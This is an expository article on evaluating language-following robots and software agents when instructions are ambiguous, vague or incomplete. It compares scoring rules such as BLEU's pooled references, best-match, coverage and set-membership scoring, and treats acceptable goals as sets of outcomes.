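# Underspecified Instructions: Scoring Robots and Agents When More Than One Outcome Is Acceptable

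## What an instruction leaves open

A language-following robot physically carries out instructions given in ordinary words, such as "wipe the table". Researchers who build these robots need to score each attempt so that they can compare systems and, often, train them on the scores. The same goes for software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The score is usually just success or failure. To assign it, an evaluator has to know what counts as carrying out the instruction, and the wording often doesn't specify that.

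A person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave while two bowls, one plastic and one metal, stand on the counter. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a planner that asks a person for help when it cannot tell which step is right. "The bowl" could mean either one, and the metal one may damage the microwave or start a fire, which the speaker didn't mention. Ren and colleagues call the instruction ambiguous when they introduce it, and in their kitchen experiments they group it with instructions that may lead to unsafe actions. Both descriptions are right, but they lead to different scores. If the only problem is ambiguity, a robot that heats the metal bowl may only have guessed badly, but if the problem is safety, it was wrong to heat that bowl whichever one the speaker had in mind.

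### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

Robotics has no settled vocabulary for what an instruction leaves open. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) reports that some papers treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing, and that vagueness is often overlooked. It defines an instruction as ambiguous when it maps to two or more distinct interpretations, as "Pick up the apple on the table" does when several apples lie there. An instruction is vague when a concept in it has no fixed boundary, as in "Clean this table thoroughly". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024), which is about testing language models, defines a vague task more simply as one that doesn't clearly indicate where to draw the line.

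The usual sign of vagueness is a borderline case. A table with one faint cup ring is neither clearly clean nor clearly dirty. The apples are not borderline cases, because each is clearly an apple.

Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more narrowly than roboticists do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the term for words and sentences with more than one meaning, such as "bat". If someone with three sisters says "I'm visiting one of my sisters", the sentence leaves out a detail but has only one meaning. By that standard "the bowl" isn't ambiguous, since "bowl" means the same thing for both objects. The wider sense is more useful here, because a robot has to close its gripper on something and an evaluator always has a particular scene to look at. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity as a property of the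 instruction and the scene together, so "the cup" is ambiguous in a room with two cups but not in a room with one.

Ding and colleagues collected about 22,000 instructions for 703 scanned indoor scenes and had three people label each one as ambiguous or not. Of the ambiguous ones, 46% used a general noun that matched several objects. The rest contained a loose adjective ("the large chair"), a direction that depends on where one stands ("to the left of"), or a verb with conflicting senses ("deal with the cup", which could mean setting it upright or throwing it away). To exclude harmless vagueness, they counted an instruction as ambiguous only if a robot would have to ask or risk a wrong guess. Still, "the large chair" looks like a case of vagueness, because it is unclear how big a chair must be to count as large. They also kept only instructions on which all three labellers agreed. This makes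 the labels dependable but removes the instructions that reasonable people disagree about, which are the ones evaluators most need help with.

An experimenter can also turn vagueness into ambiguity by listing options. Sun and colleagues say that KnowNo overlooks vagueness, which is only half fair, because Ren and colleagues did test wording such as "a few blocks" and "near the bowl". But they gave each phrase a definite goal. "A few" stood for either two or three blocks, and "near" for one of four sides of the bowl. The planner therefore faced a multiple-choice question and never had to decide how many centimetres away still counts as near.

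Missing information is a different kind of gap. Suppose someone tells the robot to give the dog its medicine, and neither the speaker nor any label in the kitchen gives the dose. The robot needs a fact it doesn't have, and it has no short list of candidates to choose from. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, make this distinction for office and programming tasks. A request with several valid interpretations leads to several complete answers, while a request that lacks critical information has no solution until someone supplies it. Missing information also differs from a poor view of the room. Sun and colleagues give the example of a toy car that the robot cannot see under the table. The robot can move and look, and what counts as success stays the same.

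Only some omissions matter. Pu and colleagues took 13 well-specified tasks from a simulated software company, deleted one or two pieces of information at a time, and ran agents on the results. The agents failed every time on 146 of the 233 shortened instructions, had mixed results on 54, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 15. The remaining 18 had become different tasks. In the paper's example, removing the ages from a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a clear request to find all users. An agent that returns every user has followed the shortened instruction but fails a check written for the original. The counts depend on the agents as well as the wording, since a more capable agent may infer what a weaker one missed.

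### Three situations that look alike

A speaker can give the same instruction, with two bowls on the counter each time, and have different things in mind, and the right score depends on which.

A speaker is indifferent when they would be equally content with either bowl, for instance because both are plastic and hold the same soup. In a plainer example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to bring someone a soda, and the Coke and the Sprite on the table are both acceptable. Some commands make the choice explicit, such as "Take any card!", which Aloni and Ciardelli (2011) analyse in *A Semantics for Imperatives* as presenting alternatives to the hearer. When the speaker is indifferent, either outcome deserves full credit. An evaluator who has stored the Coke as the one right answer will wrongly fail a robot that brings the Sprite. Asking "which one?" gains nothing here and takes a little of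 the speaker's time.

Suppose both bowls are plastic and hold soup, but the speaker wants the one with less salt and hasn't said so. Only one outcome is right, and the words don't show which. Ren and colleagues build cases like this with "Put the Coke in the drawer", where there are two drawers and the experimenters pick the intended one at random with equal odds. A robot that never asks and always opens the top drawer will be right about half the time. If the score depends only on where the Coke ended up, the same behaviour can earn full marks on one trial and none on the next. The average over many trials shows the guessing, but a single success is no evidence that the robot understood anything. So the evaluator needs a record of what the speaker wanted and a way to credit a robot for asking.

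When one bowl is plastic and the other is metal, the speaker relies on a constraint she never stated. Choosing the metal bowl should count as a failure even though it matches every word of the instruction. To explain such omissions, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,000 unclear kitchen instructions paired with clear versions, cites the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people who cooperate in conversation give as much information as the listener needs. A robot making a salad therefore shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables, because a person who wants them unwashed is expected to say so.

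*A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions* discusses a related hypothesis from the linguist Barbara Di Eugenio that a writer adds a "do not" when she expects the reader to notice a choice and probably get it wrong, as in a warning against wet-mopping parquet. If that is right, writers are least likely to state the constraints that everybody respects. However, the hypothesis concerns human readers, and a speaker may misjudge what information a robot has.

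Ivanova and colleagues sort their unclear instructions by how the robot should respond. It should always ask about preferences (42% of the total), and seldom ask in cases that common sense can settle (42.5%) or in safety cases (15.5%), though a needless question does less harm in safety cases than in the others. They call an instruction ambiguous only if some step allows several choices and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. If the user is indifferent among the choices, the instruction should fall outside this definition, because no choice is wrong.

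The distinction is hard to apply in practice. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of a robot told to make coffee and pour it into a mug, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass mug. They label this a preference, so a model that pours without asking has made a mistake. Ren and colleagues include the instruction "Bring me a cola", with Coke and Pepsi available, and accept either. "A mug" and "a cola" are the same kind of phrase, but the two groups of researchers made different decisions about what an imaginary speaker wanted. Plenty of people would accept either mug. Ivanova and colleagues also remove all earlier conversation, partly so that preference cases stay unclear, whereas a robot in a real home might remember which mug its owner used yesterday.

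### Goals as sets of acceptable outcomes

Ren and colleagues describe a scenario as an environment, an instruction and a goal, and they suggest treating the goal as a set of acceptable states that the instruction only partly specifies. We call this the acceptable set, *G*. An attempt that ends in state *s* succeeds if *s* ∈ *G* and fails otherwise. Even when only the plastic bowl is acceptable, *G* has many members, because the bowl may sit anywhere on the turntable and at any angle.

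Philosophers of language have proposed similar ideas. Aloni and Ciardelli, in *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, regard an imperative as a partial specification of a set of options. Fine (2018), in *Compliance and Command I*, defines an imperative's meaning by the actions that comply with it and the actions that contravene it. Fine's use of actions rather than end states matters for robots, because a robot might leave the plastic bowl in exactly the right place but knock a glass off the counter on its way to the microwave. An "outcome" therefore has to include what happened along the way whenever the speaker would care about it.

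A reading is one reasonable candidate for *G*. Let *P* be the outcome with the plastic bowl in the microwave and *M* the outcome with the metal one. If we ignore safety, a speaker who has one particular bowl in mind leaves two readings, {*P*} and {*M*}, and the robot doesn't know which is hers. If she is indifferent, there is one reading, {*P*, *M*}. Pooling the two separate readings also gives {*P*, *M*}, so an evaluator who records only that set can't tell an indifferent speaker from one who would be annoyed half the time. Guerdan and colleagues pool readings in this way into what they call a valid response set. When we include safety, the unstated constraint rules out *M*, so *G* is {*P*} for either kind of speaker.

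A puzzle from Alf Ross (1941) shows why an evaluator can't lengthen such a list just to be safe. In ordinary logic a statement implies any weaker one, so if the letter is in the post, then it is in the post or on fire. Commands don't work that way. "Post this letter" doesn't imply "Post this letter or burn it", since the first command doesn't permit burning anything. The same holds for success tests. A test that accepts {*P*, *M*} when the speaker wanted {*P*} gives credit for the metal bowl, so its leniency doesn't make it a safer version of the right test.

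Which outcomes are acceptable depends on what counts as "reasonable". Nobody would take "the bowl" to mean a bowl in the neighbour's kitchen, though the words permit it. People have to judge which readings are reasonable without a formula, and they won't always agree.

### Matching the words and getting the result

An outcome can fit the description and still miss what the speaker wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "I ordered filet mignon". A raw steak fits those words, but it would annoy a diner in a restaurant and suit a customer at the butcher's, so whether it is acceptable depends on the setting. An outcome can also satisfy the speaker without fitting the description. If the speaker nods at a deep plate and calls it "the bowl", a robot that heats the plate has done what the speaker wanted.

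Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, rewrote 48 computer tasks for software agents so that the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran the tasks with 20 combinations of model and controlling software, and checked separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it kept to the rules. When the constraints were ambiguous or missing, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points compared with the full instructions, while the rate of keeping to the rules fell by 73 points, a drop that a score based on completion alone would barely have reflected.

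In half of those runs, the evaluators enforced an unstated restriction. Most adults know not to put metal in a microwave, but they couldn't know that a particular data source is off limits unless somebody told them. So the result is good evidence that the two checks measure different things and weaker evidence that the agents were careless. It is fairer to call an agent careless when it could see that something was unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tests agents on 69 software operations tasks, reports that they tended to guess instead of confirming when the target of an operation was unclear. It treats holding back to confirm as separate from capability.

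### Who or what gives the verdict

In practice nobody writes out the acceptable set in full. Evaluators use a stand-in for it, and there are three common ones.

A reference is an example of a correct outcome, such as a photograph of the plastic bowl on the turntable. The evaluator scores an attempt by how closely it resembles the reference. The comparison must allow for the plastic bowl being a few centimetres to the left but still reject the metal bowl.

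A checker is hand-written code that reads the state of a simulated kitchen and returns success or failure. It might test whether a bowl's position lies inside the microwave. The programmer has to decide whether "a bowl" means one named object or any object of the type "bowl", and that choice applies to every robot that takes the test. Some checkers also read a log of what happened. Huang and colleagues' checkers do this to catch an agent that reached the right final state through a forbidden source.

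A judge is a person or a learned model that looks at the attempt, often on video, and gives a verdict. Nobody has to write a rule, so the verdict depends on the judge's own idea of what "the bowl" meant. Evaluators who use several judges commonly merge their answers into a single gold label, the verdict that counts as correct. If two judges fail the metal bowl because it is dangerous and a third passes it because it is a bowl in a microwave, the merged label is "failure", and it doesn't show that the judges understood the instruction differently.

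## Comparing an outcome with several reference answers

An evaluator who has one reference photograph of the plastic bowl on the turntable can add others that show the bowl further left or, if the speaker does not mind which bowl is used, the other bowl. The evaluator then needs a rule for comparing one attempt with several references. Much of the work on such rules comes from machine translation, because a sentence usually has many good translations and comparing with only one penalises a translator for choosing different words.

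### How BLEU pools its references

In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a way to score translation software without paying people to read every output. BLEU compares a candidate translation with one or more human translations by counting the n-grams they share. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. Simple counting is easy to fool. If the candidate is "the the the the the the the" and the reference is "The cat is on the mat", all seven candidate words occur in the reference. Papineni and colleagues therefore clip the count, so that a word earns credit only as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in that reference, and the candidate scores 2/7. For n-grams of a given length, the clipped precision is

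*pₙ* = Σ min(count in the candidate, largest count in any one reference) ÷ Σ count in the candidate

where both sums run over the different n-grams in the candidate. BLEU is the geometric mean of *p₁* to *p₄*, multiplied by a penalty if the candidates are shorter than the references.

For each n-gram, BLEU uses the largest count found in any single reference, so a translation can get credit for one phrase from one reference and for the next phrase from another. In an example from the paper, a good translation of a Chinese sentence shares "It is a guide to action" with one reference and "which" with another, and 17 of its 18 words get credit. Combining references this way does no harm because they all mean the same thing.

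Reference answers for an unclear request may describe different goals. Suppose one person takes a request to mean "place the cup on the shelf", another takes it to mean "place the bowl in the sink", and the robot's plan is "place the cup in the sink". A score based on word overlap with either reference credits all six words of the plan, since "the" occurs twice in each reference. It also credits four of the five word pairs, all except "cup in". The pair "place the" occurs in both references, "the cup" in the first, and "in the" and "the sink" in the second. Yet neither person wanted the cup in the sink.

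The join lowers the precision for longer n-grams. Two of the plan's four three-word runs match a reference, but none of its three four-word runs do, so full BLEU would be zero if computed on this sentence alone. But BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so one bad join hardly changes the total. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for averages and warn that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgements.

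The same mistake is possible without any text. An evaluator who records the acceptable objects as {cup, bowl} and the acceptable places as {shelf, sink} accepts four outcomes, although the two readings allow only two of them. To succeed, an outcome has to satisfy one whole reading. This also applies to goal conditions in simulators.

### Best match, average and coverage

An evaluator can avoid the mixing by comparing the attempt with each reference separately and then combining the results. For chat systems, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, keep only the best match:

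score(*y*, *R*) = max *d*(*y*, *r*) over all references *r* in *R*

Here *y* is the system's output, *R* is the set of references and *d* is any similarity measure. Another option is to average *d* over the references. The table shows the results of applying the rules to the cup and the bowl, using BLEU's formula with single words and word pairs only.

| Rule | "Place the cup on the shelf" (matches a reference) | "Place the cup in the sink" (matches neither) |
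|---|---|---|
| Pool the references, as BLEU does | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Take the best match | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Average over the references | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Averaging over the reference answers gives the right plan and the wrong one nearly the same score, because a plan that fits one reading exactly loses marks for not resembling the other. It can even favour an outcome that nobody wants. If one reading puts the bowl on the left shelf and another on the right, averaging squared distances gives the best score to a bowl halfway between them, which may be on the floor.

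Taking the best match is the sounder rule when any of the references would be acceptable, but it has weaknesses. A score of 0.71 is high for a wrong plan, so someone has to decide how close a match must be to pass. A single bad reference is also enough to let a bad attempt pass. Raters judged 5% of the replies inappropriate in a sample of the extra references that Gupta and colleagues had collected. If the speaker had one particular reading in mind, the best match also rewards a robot that chose the other.

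Gupta and colleagues use a different rule, coverage, for systems that produce several outputs. For each reference it takes the closest output, and then it averages over the references:

coverage(*Y*, *R*) = (1/|*R*|) Σ max *d*(*y*, *r*)

The sum runs over the references and the maximum over the outputs *y* in *Y*. If *Y* has only one member, coverage is the same as the average, so it is a poor rule for a single attempt. Papineni and colleagues give a related reason not to reward a translation for containing more of the references' words. With the references "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" contains the most reference words but is a bad translation. Likewise, a robot could cover both readings of "the bowl" by putting both bowls in the microwave. Coverage makes sense when the task is to list the possibilities, for example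 so that the speaker can choose.

### What extra references changed

Extra references raise scores. Papineni and colleagues report that a human translator scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four on a set of about 500 sentences. Scores based on different numbers of references are not comparable. However, the five sets of translations they tested ranked the same when they used one randomly chosen reference per news story. They concluded that single references might be enough for a big test set if the references don't all come from the same translator.

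It matters more whether the scores agree with people's judgments. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tested this on 22 English-to-German translation systems from a 2019 competition. It compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with a ranking from human ratings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The competition's own reference gave 0.72, and a newly commissioned translation gave 0.76. Using both gave 0.75, so adding the competition's reference to the new one didn't improve agreement.

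A single paraphrased reference did better. Freitag and colleagues asked linguists to change the wording and structure of the competition's reference as much as they could while keeping its meaning. With this paraphrase as the only reference, τ rose to 0.79, even though raters had found the paraphrase slightly less accurate than the original (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Scores were much lower with the paraphrase. The score of the system that people rated best fell from 43.6 to 15.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, but its rank by score among the seven systems that people rated highest rose from sixth to first.

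Freitag and colleagues attribute this to translators' tendency to follow the word order and phrasing of the source. Software that does the same gets extra matches, many of them on stock phrases such as the German for "he said". Two ordinary references both reflect this tendency, so the second adds little variety. If this explanation is right, references help when they differ in the ways that acceptable answers differ. For the same reason, ten demonstrations by an operator who always puts the bowl at the back of the turntable would be a weak set of references.

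In conversation, good replies differ in content as well as wording. Someone who calls to report a break-in might hear "When was this break-in?" or "Is anyone hurt or injured?" Gupta and colleagues collected four extra replies for each of 6,740 points in written conversations. They had people rate five replies, four from software and one from a person, at each of 100 points. They compared the ratings with scores from a version of BLEU that uses only single words and word pairs. The rank correlation was only 0.03 with one reference but 0.21 with five. It rose steeply until there were three to five references and levelled off at about eight.

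That is a clear improvement, but 0.21 is still weak. The same version of BLEU scored human replies below three of the four systems when it used one reference, but well above all four when it used several. Even with several references, one system stayed slightly ahead of the human replies on two measures that compare word meanings instead of the words themselves, so Gupta and colleagues go a little too far in saying that multiple references consistently rank human replies highest. In summarisation, *References Matter* (2025) reports that more references improved agreement with people on one collection of summaries but left it unchanged or slightly reduced it on another.

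A reference can also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) looked at annual translation competitions in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the software's output. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first for five of six language pairs, but in 2024 it ranked first for none of three. Across the three years, between 19% and 87% of the human reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

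Kim and colleagues then deliberately damaged references, for instance by replacing the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso. Even the two most robust scoring methods, both trained on human ratings, gave the same translation a higher score against the reference with the wrong name in about a quarter of cases. A wrong name in a translation is much like a photograph of the wrong bowl, because nearly everything else matches. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the evidence on how much reference quality matters overall as inconclusive.

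### Writing down billions of translations

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, argued that measures like BLEU fail because they use too few reference translations. They tried to write down all the correct translations of a sentence. There are too many to list one by one, so they built a tool that stores the alternatives for each phrase and combines them. For a Spanish phrase about the Italian prime minister, an annotator enters "prime minister", "PM" and "head of government" once, then reuses that set in larger patterns such as "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". The result is a network in which every path from start to finish is a complete translation.

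Annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. Combining all the annotators' work gave a median of about 20 billion paths per sentence for each language. The HyTER score is the smallest number of edits that turns a candidate into one of these paths, divided by the length of that path. This is the best-match rule with billions of references, and a perfect translation should score zero.

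Dreyer and Marcu also tried combining the annotators' networks phrase by phrase, which added paths that neither of two annotators' networks contained, such as "the approval level was practically zero". Like BLEU, this method pools the references, but it merges two lists of alternatives only if they translate the same stretch of the source and share at least one wording. A list with only "cup" and a list with only "bowl" would therefore stay separate. Free mixing is safe for synonyms, but it creates outcomes that nobody accepted when one choice depends on another, as the place depends on the object in the example above.

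Scoring with HyTER's billions of references was more accurate than scoring with BLEU and four references for Chinese, but not for Arabic. Dreyer and Marcu compared scores for single sentences with the amount of correction that human editors had found necessary. For Chinese, the correlation was 0.71 with HyTER and 0.61 with BLEU. For Arabic, it was 0.64 with HyTER and 0.68 with BLEU. HyTER also required two hours or more per sentence from each annotator, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators.

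### One query for each reading

HyTER's paths are different wordings of one meaning, whereas AMBROSIA, a collection of ambiguous questions about databases, stores different meanings separately. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *A Benchmark for Parsing Ambiguous Questions into Database Queries*, built it from 846 small databases and 1,277 questions. For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" may be a request for the classes that all the gyms have in common or for a separate list of classes for each gym. Each reading has its own query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases.

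The evaluator runs a model's query and compares the result with that of each stored query. Queries that return the same data count as the same answer, so one stored query can represent all the ways of writing it. Similarly, a robot evaluator would compare what happened in the kitchen and ignore how the plan was worded. A wrong query can still return the right data by chance, especially when the tables average only three to five rows.

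Because each reading has its own query, a model can't earn credit by combining halves of two readings. Saparina and Lapata also handle the case where a combination is itself a sensible reading. "Who issued CD Special?" may ask for the bank, the branch, or both, and "both" has a query of its own. (They call this question vague, but it is ambiguous in the sense used above.)

Saparina and Lapata measured recall (the share of the stored queries that a model produced) and how often the model found every reading of a question. They told the models that a question might be ambiguous and asked for a query for each reading. The best model in 2024, Llama 3 70B, had a recall of 31% on ambiguous questions and 65% on clear ones, and it found every reading of only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. It also produced some readings far more often than others. For phrases like "the writers and editors on a work-for-hire",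 98% of its correct queries applied "on a work-for-hire" to both groups.

These models are old now, but the results show that the choice of scoring rule can hide a model's failure to give more than one reading. A model that always returns the same reading gets full marks under the best-match rule, but half marks under coverage when there are two readings. The difference may not matter to someone who wants one correct answer, but it matters to someone who relies on the model to detect unclear questions.

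### Grouping verbs by sense

Several labels can also be correct at once. imSitu is a collection of 126,102 photographs for testing software that names the main activity in a picture. Each photograph came from a web search for one of 504 verbs, and that verb is its gold label. A picture of a marching band therefore has the label "marching", and a model that answers "performing" is scored as wrong under exact matching, which is a familiar bias of single gold labels.

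*Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (Yao, Jarvis and Jiang, 2025) replaces the single verb with groups of verbs. The researchers used Llama 3.2 90B, a vision-language model, to list all the verbs that fit each picture. They used another model to turn each picture-verb pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then clustered these lists, first within each verb to separate its senses and then across verbs to group similar senses. The average picture belonged to 3.6 of the resulting 655 clusters. An answer counts as correct if it appears in any cluster that contains the picture.

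Accuracy for the best model they trained rose from 56% with exact matching to 72% with clusters. About 5 points of the gain came from synonyms of the gold verb and about 11 from verbs that describe the picture from another perspective, like "performing" for the band. A dictionary of synonyms alone raised accuracy only to 58%. The best-match rule suits this task because the band is both marching and performing.

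Yao and colleagues also checked 100 pictures by hand. People accepted 82 of the same model's answers, compared with 79 under clusters and 62 under exact matching. The clusters were much closer to human judgement than exact matching in this sample, but they contain errors. One cluster for a picture of a cyclist includes "carting", and the model that supplied the verbs described a sitting person as "standing". That model's mistakes become part of the standard used to score other models.

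### When an answer is missing from the list

An evaluator has good reason to pass an attempt that matches a correct reference, but a failure to match any reference shows only that nobody has written that answer down. References are a sample of the acceptable answers, and even an enormous sample can miss ordinary ones. Dreyer and Marcu compared their networks with translations that other people wrote independently. On average, the distance to the nearest path was 19% of that path's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half the edits involved small optional words, obvious equivalents such as "this" for "that", or spelling.

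The verb clusters also miss valid answers, and this affects some systems more than others. When GPT-4o mini chose from the 504 verbs without special training, people accepted 56 of 100 answers, but only 39 were correct according to the clusters. At least 17 answers that people found valid were therefore counted as errors. For the best trained model, the two totals differed by only three. Cluster scores therefore exaggerate the trained model's lead over GPT-4o mini.

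Adding more references from the same source may still leave out acceptable answers, because people who work alike tend to omit the same ones. If every operator lifted the bowl by its rim, a robot that slides it into the microwave on a tray may match none of the stored demonstrations, however many there are. An evaluator can have a person inspect the attempts that match no reference and add the acceptable ones to the list. The evaluator must then rescore earlier robots against the longer list, or later robots will seem better merely because more of their answers count.

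## Turning a set of acceptable outcomes into a score

Suppose an evaluator has written down the set of acceptable outcomes for each instruction in a test. If an instruction has only one reading, the evaluator only has to check whether the outcome is in the set. If it has several, the evaluator has to decide how to score an outcome that fits one reading but not another.

### Accepting any valid response

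Guerdan and colleagues define the valid response set as all responses that are correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instruction. In their example, a rater must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, knowing "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for fans of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, knowing it as a wartime slur. Both answers are in the valid response set, but a gold label records only one.

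Let *Y* be a system's response to an item, *g* the gold label and *V* the valid response set. The usual score is P(*Y* = *g*), the share of items on which the response matches the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose P(*Y* ∈ *V*), the share of items on which the response is in the valid set, and call it the true performance.

Suppose a test has 100 items. Seventy have one valid answer, and the system gets 56 of them right. The other 30 have two valid answers each. The system gives a valid answer to all 30, but only 15 of its answers match the gold label. Its gold-label score is (56 + 15)/100 = 71%, and its set-membership score is (56 + 30)/100 = 86%. The 15-point difference comes from valid answers that gold-label scoring counts as wrong.

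Guerdan and colleagues illustrate this gap with an experiment on randomly generated data, without human ratings or language model responses. The gold-label score was too low, and the error grew with the proportion of items that had several valid answers. The direction of the error follows from the definitions. If the gold label is always in the valid set, every response that matches it is also in the set, so the gold-label score can't be higher than the membership score. The size of the gap in a real test depends on how often systems give valid answers that differ from the gold label, which synthetic data can't show.

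The choice of score can also change which system looks better. Suppose a second system gets 54 of the 70 clear items right and gives the gold label on the other 30. It scores 84% by either measure, which is 13 points ahead of the first system when scored against gold labels but 2 points behind when scored by set membership.

When a yes-or-no question is scored by set membership and both answers are valid, neither answer can fail. The item then adds the same amount to every system's score and doesn't help the evaluator judge which system is better. Guerdan and colleagues argue against simply removing unclear items, since many people regard judgements about safety and harm as inherently subjective. An evaluator can keep the unclear items and report results on the clear ones separately.

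### Bounds from partial knowledge

Writing out the valid set for every item takes a lot of work and is only practical for a test whose items don't change. Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to bound the true performance with less information. They give no formulas, so the calculations below follow their verbal descriptions and assume that the gold label is always valid.

The prevalence bound applies when the evaluator knows roughly what proportion of the items have several valid answers, perhaps from checking a random sample, but not which items they are. In the example, the true performance is at least the gold-label score of 71%. The system missed the gold label on 29 items, and 30 items have several valid answers, so all 29 misses could be valid and the upper end of the range is 100%. In general, the upper end is the gold-label score plus the proportion of items with several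 valid answers, capped at 100%. If only 10 of the 100 items had several valid answers, it would be 81%.

For the partition bound, the evaluator also knows which items are unclear. The 14 misses on clear items are then definite errors, and only the 15 misses on unclear items could be valid, so the interval is 71% to 86%. The true figure is at the very top because the example assumes that all 15 were valid. (The paper defines the unclear group as items with one or more valid responses. This must be a slip for "more than one", because the items with exactly one form the other group.)

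To find the unclear items with little effort, Guerdan and colleagues suggest picking those on which human raters, or a model's own responses, agree least. But Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that a language model's answers may vary because it doesn't know the fact, because the question has several good answers, or because the question is unclear. If a hard but clear question ends up in the unclear group, the only harm is that the interval becomes wider than necessary.

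The opposite mistake, treating an unclear item as clear, is worse. It can happen when all the raters choose the same reading and don't notice the other one. Suppose 10 of the 30 unclear items end up in the clear group for this reason, and the system missed the gold label on 5 of them. The evaluator counts those 5 as definite errors, and the upper end drops to 81%, below the true performance of 86%.

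### When the gold label is not a valid answer

Image classification provides real data on the same change of scoring rule. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 of the pictures with every category that applied. About 38% of these pictures had more than one valid label. The researchers then counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of the picture's valid labels.

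Across 13 models, accuracy changed by −0.1 to +10.8 percentage points. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. The most accurate model, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's training images, fell from 90.1% to 90.0%.

EVA-02's score could fall only because some gold labels were invalid. On nearly 10% of the pictures, the annotators found at least one valid label, but the original label wasn't among them. EVA-02 lost credit on 5.8% of the pictures and gained it on 5.7%, so its score barely changed overall, while GPT-4o lost credit on 3.6% and gained it on 9.6%. Kisel and colleagues report that models that depended more on ImageNet's training data gained less, presumably because they had learned its labelling mistakes. A gold-label score is therefore a safe lower bound only when the gold labels are valid, and both of the intervals above depend on that.

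Some of the gains come from the 4.3% of pictures to which no category applied, not from accepting multiple answers. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer to these pictures as correct. Strictly, no answer can belong to an empty set, so every model should have failed on them. Leaving them out would have been cleaner than marking every answer right or every answer wrong. The problem is easier to fix in robotics. If a robot is asked for a bowl and the kitchen has none, the right response is to say so, and the evaluator can add that response to the set of acceptable outcomes.

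The new labels also moved one classifier from third place to fifth, although the top two kept their places. An earlier relabelling project, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), had found that progress on the original labels had become less closely linked to progress on corrected ones over time. One would expect this as systems improve, because the differences between good systems become small compared with the errors in the labels.

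But accepting any valid label can be too generous. In one set-up, Kisel and colleagues asked models to name the main object in a picture but gave full credit for any object on the list. For a picture labelled "T-shirt", "sunglasses" and "bubble", all three answers pass. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who extended the relabelling to all 1,000 categories in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call this scoring permissive. They therefore also tested models on cropped pictures that each contain a single labelled object, so that only one answer is right. Similarly, an evaluator testing a robot can remove one of the two bowls. If the robot still can't heat the remaining bowl, the wording of the instruction isn't causing the failure.

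### Three rules for several readings

An evaluator who keeps the readings separate, instead of pooling them, can also take account of which one the speaker probably meant. Suppose reading *i* has the acceptable set *Gᵢ*, and the speaker meant that reading with probability *pᵢ*. There are three natural ways to score an outcome *s*:

- Any reading: the score is 1 if *s* is in at least one *Gᵢ*, and 0 otherwise. This is the rule that Guerdan and colleagues propose.
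- Weighted: the score is the sum of *pᵢ* over all the readings whose set contains *s*.
- Every reading: the score is 1 if *s* is in all the *Gᵢ*, and 0 otherwise.

Leaving safety aside for now, suppose the speaker in the two-bowl example meant the plastic bowl with probability 0.8 and the metal one with probability 0.2. In a second example, suppose "move a few blocks" means either 2 to 3 blocks or 3 to 5 blocks, with equal probability.

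| Outcome | Any reading | Weighted | Every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heats the plastic bowl | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Heats the metal bowl | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Moves 2 blocks | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves 3 blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves 5 blocks | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves 6 blocks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of "a few" overlap, so a robot that moves three blocks satisfies the speaker whichever reading she had in mind. But the readings of "the bowl" don't overlap, so under the every-reading rule all robots fail unless the evaluator also counts asking which bowl she meant as a response.

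### Which rule fits which speaker

When a speaker is equally happy with the Coke or the Sprite, all three rules give 1 for either drink, provided that the evaluator writes a single set {Coke, Sprite}. If the evaluator instead treats the drinks as two separate readings, the every-reading rule fails both, and the weighted rule gives the less popular one a lower score, although the speaker doesn't care which one it is. Only the any-reading rule still gives the right score, so it is the safest choice for an evaluator who is confident that the speaker is indifferent but unsure how the sets were drawn up.

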